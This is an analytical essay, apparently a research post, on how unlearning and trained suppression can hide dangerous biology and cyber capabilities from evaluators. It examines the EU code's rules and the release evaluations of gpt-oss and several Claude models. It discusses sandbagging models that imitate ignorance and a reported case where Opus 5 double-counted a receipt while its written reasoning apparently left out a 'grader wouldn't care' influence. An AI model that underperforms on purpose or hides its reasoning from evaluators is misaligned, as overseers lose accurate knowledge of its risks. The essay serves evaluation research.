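Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for some of their defeaters, so that a moderate underestimate does not lead to a dangerous release. If danger begins at 60%, the developer could require a score below 50%. That margin would protect against a prompt or tool that adds up to 10 points, and is a sensible way to deal with ordinary gaps in elicitation.

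Suppression can hide far more than 10 points. Heron lost 47, so a margin wide enough to cover its full recovery would put the pass mark at 60 − 47 = 13%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so even a model with no knowledge of biology would fail.

The margin becomes useful again if the developer applies it after retraining. A model that scores 40% after the best retraining the evaluators can do has a margin of 20 points. If the weights are open or stolen, that margin also has to cover what attackers could gain from better data or future methods. Outside testers can apply the margin only if they are allowed to retrain the model or can check retraining done by someone else.

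### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet them, but companies may choose another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission due to begin a year later.

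Companies that sign the European Commission's Code commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning among the suggested methods. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do. The Code defines elicitation as work toward measuring the full range of capabilities that people can likely attain, so it doesn't matter why an ability is missing from the answers, which avoids the gap in C8.x. Signatories must also minimise the risk of deception during tests, which the glossary describes as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". Its example is a model that evades oversight, but the wording doesn't require a motive, so imitated ignorance might count.

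The Code's list of example mitigations does not name unlearning, but it does include training a model to refuse or give unhelpful responses, which would seem to cover suppression. Where a release decision depends on a mitigation, signatories must test how well it works, including under attacks such as fine-tuning. Their report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For Heron, that should mean reporting the 33% score beside one much closer to 80%.

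It is less certain which version of Heron testers would get. The Code says evaluation teams should have, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A helpful-only version is trained to answer every request. If unlearning counts as a mitigation, testers should get the checkpoint from before Heron's unlearning. But a developer who regards unlearning as a fact about the model could remove Heron's refusals and leave the unlearning in place. Testers would then have a cooperative model that still imitates ignorance. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but extra time wouldn't make up for having the wrong version.

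A low score could also reduce outside scrutiny. Signatories may skip independent evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, which Heron would easily meet in biology. Another is that the developer knows of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. A developer who has seen retraining restore Heron's score could not honestly claim this, but one who never retrained it might. The Code's elicitation rules also apply to these benchmark tests, so the developer should have tried fine-tuning Heron before relying on its score.

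## Release decisions that relied on lower capability: gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5

Heron is invented, but developers have released real models partly because the models fell short of some dangerous ability. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in August 2025, as did Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 in 2026. No public evidence suggests that either company trained these models to answer like a novice. Such training would have made some of the evidence behind the release decisions nearly worthless, though some would still have been sound.

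### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

gpt-oss is a pair of language models whose weights anyone can download, so OpenAI could not withdraw them after release. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a capability threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without it.

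Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. They therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as such an attacker would. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, and could train an existing model further but could not build one like gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

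OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. OpenAI then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. It compared the results mainly with those of o3, an OpenAI model it had judged to be below its High capability threshold, and also with those of three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

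| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that papers rarely spell out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

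SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

On the long-form questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused them all. Human experts score about 20%, and the retrained model scored higher. The original 0% badly understated what the model could do, but the refusals made it obvious that the test had not measured ability.

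The cybersecurity training had much less effect. The team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, and its score on harder ones rose slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network exercises without hints. Other ways of drawing out ability, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four points.

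Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. These failures alone don't show real weakness, because the mistakes Cedar copied in the auditing game looked just as ordinary. Better evidence of weakness is that direct training on similar challenges barely raised the score.

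OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because at least one other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

### If gpt-oss had gone through unlearning

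OpenAI's procedure would probably have exposed most kinds of trained ignorance. In the models Che and colleagues tested, a few steps of retraining restored most of the lost score. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for far longer, on material that included the WMDP biology questions. A control model would matter less than usual because OpenAI needed to know how dangerous the model could become, regardless of where the ability came from.

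The main weakness is that Wallace and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning, which can only reward good answers that the model produces. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each question. On a question with four options, blind guessing produces at least one right answer 99% of the time. But if suppression leaves the model able to write a correct long answer only once in 1,000 attempts, at least one of the 16 is correct just 1.6% of the time, so training has almost nothing to reward. Ryd and colleagues had this problem with their sandbagging models and solved it by first training them to copy a teacher's answers. Wallace and colleagues tried such training only briefly, and only for cybersecurity. Their biology training included multiple-choice questions, which would have helped, but it would be wise to add training on a teacher's answers when testing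 an unlearned model.

They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and the result gives some reassurance that gpt-oss had little hidden capability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in the training data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on general tests and, after the team removed o4-mini's refusals too, in biology. A model that had gone through unlearning would normally do much worse in biology than its general ability suggests.

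The comparison is less encouraging about data filtering. Halving the material left the model with about the same ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of theirs and got models that resisted long retraining. The difference isn't surprising, because a model that reads 20 of the 40 documents containing a fact will probably still learn it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the competing open models, so they underestimated what those models could do and may have overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk, because "little added risk" can justify a long series of releases, each slightly more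 dangerous than the one before.

Trained ignorance could do the most damage in comparisons between models. If unlearning had lowered gpt-oss's scores, the model would have appeared well behind its rivals in a comparison of released versions, and releasing it would have looked harmless. Only its scores after retraining would have corrected that impression.

Even those scores may become harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues think small open models may eventually reach High, and they suggest developing methods, such as TAR, that stop users from retraining a model for certain tasks. If a model had this protection, a reassuring score after retraining would be weaker evidence of safety.

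### Claude Opus 4.7 and an unexplained reduction

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too risky to release widely because of its hacking ability. It decided to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.7 was less advanced than Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, and added in brackets that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Reducing an ability differentially means lowering it more than other abilities, which is also the aim of unlearning.

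The announcement gives no method and no size of effect. It doesn't even establish that the experiments worked. The possible methods have very different implications:

| Possible method | What a low cyber score would suggest | How the ability might return |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering cyber material out of the training data | The model learned less | By learning the material, at about the usual cost |
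| Leaving out practice on cyber tasks | The model never developed the skill fully | With practice, or as general ability improves |
| Unlearning, or penalising good answers | The skill may still be in the weights | Perhaps after brief retraining |
| Training the model to refuse | Little about the skill | By getting past the refusals |

The published results do not show which of these is right. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Opus 4.7's cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although the new model was better at software engineering. The two skills overlap heavily, so one would expect them to improve together. A successful reduction in cyber ability would produce this pattern, but it could also be an unintended effect of what Anthropic trained the model to do.

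Another blogger, jcmunera, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. jcmunera calls the gap intentional, but the scores don't establish that, because Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general and would presumably have scored higher anyway. Measuring the effect of the reduction would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the reduction.

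The release did not depend on the reduction alone, because Anthropic also added automatic filters that detect and block high-risk requests. It invited security professionals to apply for access for legitimate work. Users could reach Opus 4.7 only through Anthropic and its cloud partners, so they couldn't download the weights and retrain them. Suppression could be a reasonable extra safeguard for a service like this, but to find out whether Opus 4.7 actually lacks the skill, an outside tester would first have to ask what Anthropic had done.

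### Claude Opus 5: a skill that nobody taught

Anthropic was clearer about Claude Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it in July, says that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Any cyber skill it has probably came from general improvements. For the tests, Anthropic turned off its usual protective filters and compared the model with the older Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

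| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
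| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into exploits, which are working attacks. But the UK AI Security Institute tested early versions on simulated company networks and judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly protected ones. Opus 5 completed one of the simulated attacks in eight of ten attempts. The simulations contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so success may depend less on the ability to build a difficult exploit.

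Not teaching a skill is very different from suppressing it. When a developer leaves out cyber training, nothing in training pushes the model to score below its ability. The score may still understate what the model could do with better tools or some practice, as any score can. But an evaluator can use ordinary elicitation methods without having to suspect that the developer trained the model to defeat them.

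A model can still acquire a skill that its developer left out of training. Opus 4.8 produced two complete exploits in the Chrome test and Opus 5 produced 99, without any deliberate cyber training. A developer who relies on leaving a skill out therefore has to test every new model for it. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi suspected that the model's smaller size also limited its cyber ability, and predicted that keeping models small and avoiding cyber training would not work for long.

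The scores cannot prove which explanation is right. A developer could in principle suppress a model's ability to exploit flaws but not its ability to find them, and might get similar scores. We have reason to think Opus 5 was simply less skilled because of Anthropic's account of its training. An auditor with access to the training records could check that account, then retrain the model on some exploitation tasks and test it on unrelated ones.

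According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*, Anthropic gave Opus 5 relatively relaxed restrictions because it found the model less able to exploit flaws. Users could ask it to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers fix their own software, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to target.

### CB-1 and CB-2

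Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but doesn't claim to have proved it. The company finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any given model crosses the CB-1 threshold. It had already applied CB-1 protections to weaker models as a precaution, so it applied them to Opus 5 too. These protections include real-time filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the weights.

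Trained ignorance would hardly affect this part of the decision, because it doesn't rest on inability. If Anthropic had used unlearning and Opus 5's virology scores had dropped to chance, the model would still be broadly more capable than the earlier ones, and the same reasoning would justify protections. The precaution would fail only if Anthropic began accepting a low biology score as a reason to remove the protections.

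Anthropic did conclude that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2, but the automated tests alone would not have supported that conclusion. On a test of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, and experts averaged 0.22. Opus 5 also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether modified versions of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. On a test of designing RNA sequences, it did better than three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken it.

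Anthropic had also recently made the threshold harder to reach. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the earlier definition covered a model that could significantly help people develop new weapons, while the revised one covers only a model that can replace scarce experts. thezvi thinks this weakens the policy, because attackers also face many smaller obstacles that a model could help them overcome. Under the older wording, it would have been harder to argue from the automated results that Opus 5 fell short of the threshold.

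### Three runs of a protein-design task

Part of the evidence that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 came from a small trial. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to run a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. One run gave up on telling the two targets apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. Both Opus 5 runs got stuck in long rounds of checking their own work.

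With only three runs, if the two models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, the success would belong to Mythos 5 a third of the time by luck. Anthropic does have other evidence. It saw the same habit use up the time on several other tasks. When it let both models study earlier attempts at the RNA task and improve on them, Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. The difference was small, but it fits the idea that Opus 5 is weaker at long projects.

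In the Opus 5 review, thezvi rejects the argument, writing that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit." Somebody running an expensive project would notice that the model had stopped producing anything, and would change the instructions or try again. Better instructions or a lower effort setting might have been enough.

Anthropic's best reply is that CB-2 concerns a model that can replace a leading specialist, and a model that needs close supervision can't do that. Its short automated tests were also designed to bring out as much ability as possible, so they may overstate how useful the model would be in a real laboratory. This is a fair point about scientific judgment, but it is less convincing about getting stuck. The threshold assumes a well-resourced team, and a team member wouldn't need to be a world-leading virologist to notice that the model had been silent for eight hours.

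Under the inability template, this is a dispute about ordinary elicitation. The automated tests suggest that Opus 5 has many of the component skills, but a bad working habit may keep it from combining them. If prompting or a little training could break the habit, the trial measured the habit more than the limit of the model's ability, and the result could mislead an evaluator even if nobody intended it to.

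Anthropic also ran no expert red-teaming sessions or trials with human participants, which might have settled the matter. It skipped them because it had concluded that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, but that conclusion was part of what they would have checked. The company had reasoned similarly about Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) judged not to advance beyond Mythos Preview. Reviewing Opus 4.8, thezvi warned that a company might hold back a stronger model as too dangerous, then use its existence to justify taking fewer precautions with a weaker one. thezvi did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8.

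Trained ignorance would have made Anthropic's argument look stronger. Critics could cite Opus 5's high scores on the automated tests against the failed protein project. If unlearning had suppressed Opus 5's knowledge of biology, it would probably have done badly on both, and Anthropic could have skipped the human trials with even less objection.

### Which version Anthropic tested

Anthropic ran the automated biology tests on a helpful-only version of Opus 5 and on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. For each test, it reported the highest score any of these versions achieved.

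Taking the highest score across snapshots defends well against suppression that a developer adds late in training, because one of the snapshots may predate it. It gives no protection if the developer adds the suppression before the first snapshot that evaluators test.

The helpful-only version is less useful for this purpose. Opus 5's system card mentions helpful-only training that starts from the model's own weights, and a version trained this way would inherit any suppressed knowledge along with the suppression. In the auditing game, training against refusals did not restore either sandbagger's hidden ability.

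Some safeguards are separate from a model's weights, which makes it much simpler to test the model without them. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5 with additional protections. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where those protections do not trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. Testing Mythos 5 therefore shows what the weights can do.

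Anthropic had also planned a safeguard for Fable 5 that would have limited some answers without telling the user, but withdrew it within 48 hours. To an outside tester, a limited answer could have looked like the model's best effort, much as an ELM model's answers do. But Anthropic could have switched the safeguard off and tested again, which nobody can do when the suppression is in the weights.

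### The audit of 850 transcripts

Anthropic also looked for signs that Opus 5 had underperformed on purpose. It sampled 850 transcripts: 500 from the CB-1 tests of a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from cyber tests, and 150 from AI research tests. An AI grader rated each from 1 to 10 for signs of sandbagging or other strange behaviour, and 18 scored above 1.

In 16 of those, the model found a way to get more points from the grading system but decided that using it would be cheating. The other two came from a biology task. In one, the model left some limitations out of its answer because it considered them outside the task. In the other, it had trouble with its tools and gave an answer that differed from the one it had just described. Anthropic generally saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

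This is useful evidence against strategic sandbagging. If a model sandbagged in all 500 biology transcripts and had an independent 1% chance of revealing its plan in each (an invented rate), the chance that it would never reveal the plan would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi says Anthropic relied on similar reasoning for an earlier model, assuming that a sandbagging model would probably write down its intentions at least once. thezvi doubts that this assumption will continue to hold, and thinks it may fail just when a model becomes dangerous.

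Opus 5's system card gives some support for that doubt. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 found a receipt that it might count twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would count both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases about a grader who probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. Opus 5's final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap. The tool's translations may be wrong, but the example suggests that written reasoning can leave out something that influences the answer.

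For trained suppression, the audit is close to useless, because an unlearned model has no plan to reveal, however many transcripts the grader reads.

The audit also left out the tests that mattered most for CB-2. Its biology transcripts all came from the CB-1 tests, where Anthropic was going to apply protections anyway. Anthropic's list of what was in the sample includes no transcripts from the CB-2 tests or the protein-design trial.

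### Opus 5.5 and current practice

The gap in cyber capability that had justified lighter restrictions lasted about two months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation it covers. Anthropic kept its policy on what users may ask for, but set the filters to block more borderline requests for now.

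Fable 5.1, which came out earlier in September with stronger cyber skills than Opus 5, also lets all users look for flaws in source code, so this lighter restriction did not depend on low capability.

Anthropic still treats its models as having CB-1 capabilities without requiring proof, including the small and fast Haiku 5.5. It judged that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2. It did use expert red-teamers for this model, and Anthropic (2026) reports that they found it poor at generating new ideas and prone to scientific errors that non-specialists missed. Anthropic again relied partly on a comparison, arguing that Opus 5.5 had not overcome the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds that earlier judgment "with some uncertainty", so the judgment about Opus 5.5 is uncertain too.

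Opus 5.5 nevertheless has the broader biology safeguards that Anthropic first used for Fable 5, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm, so Anthropic is not relying on the CB-2 finding alone. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have only the narrower safeguards of Opus 5, because Anthropic judged these two models much weaker at developing new weapons. Both struggled with long, open-ended research tasks, and Haiku 5.5 went through only automated tests.

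These smaller models still get lighter restrictions if they score low in biology. There is no sign that Anthropic used unlearning on either of them. If a developer did use it on a similar model, the low score would be a poor reason to narrow the filters, because a user who found the right prompt could reach the suppressed knowledge with fewer protections to stop them.
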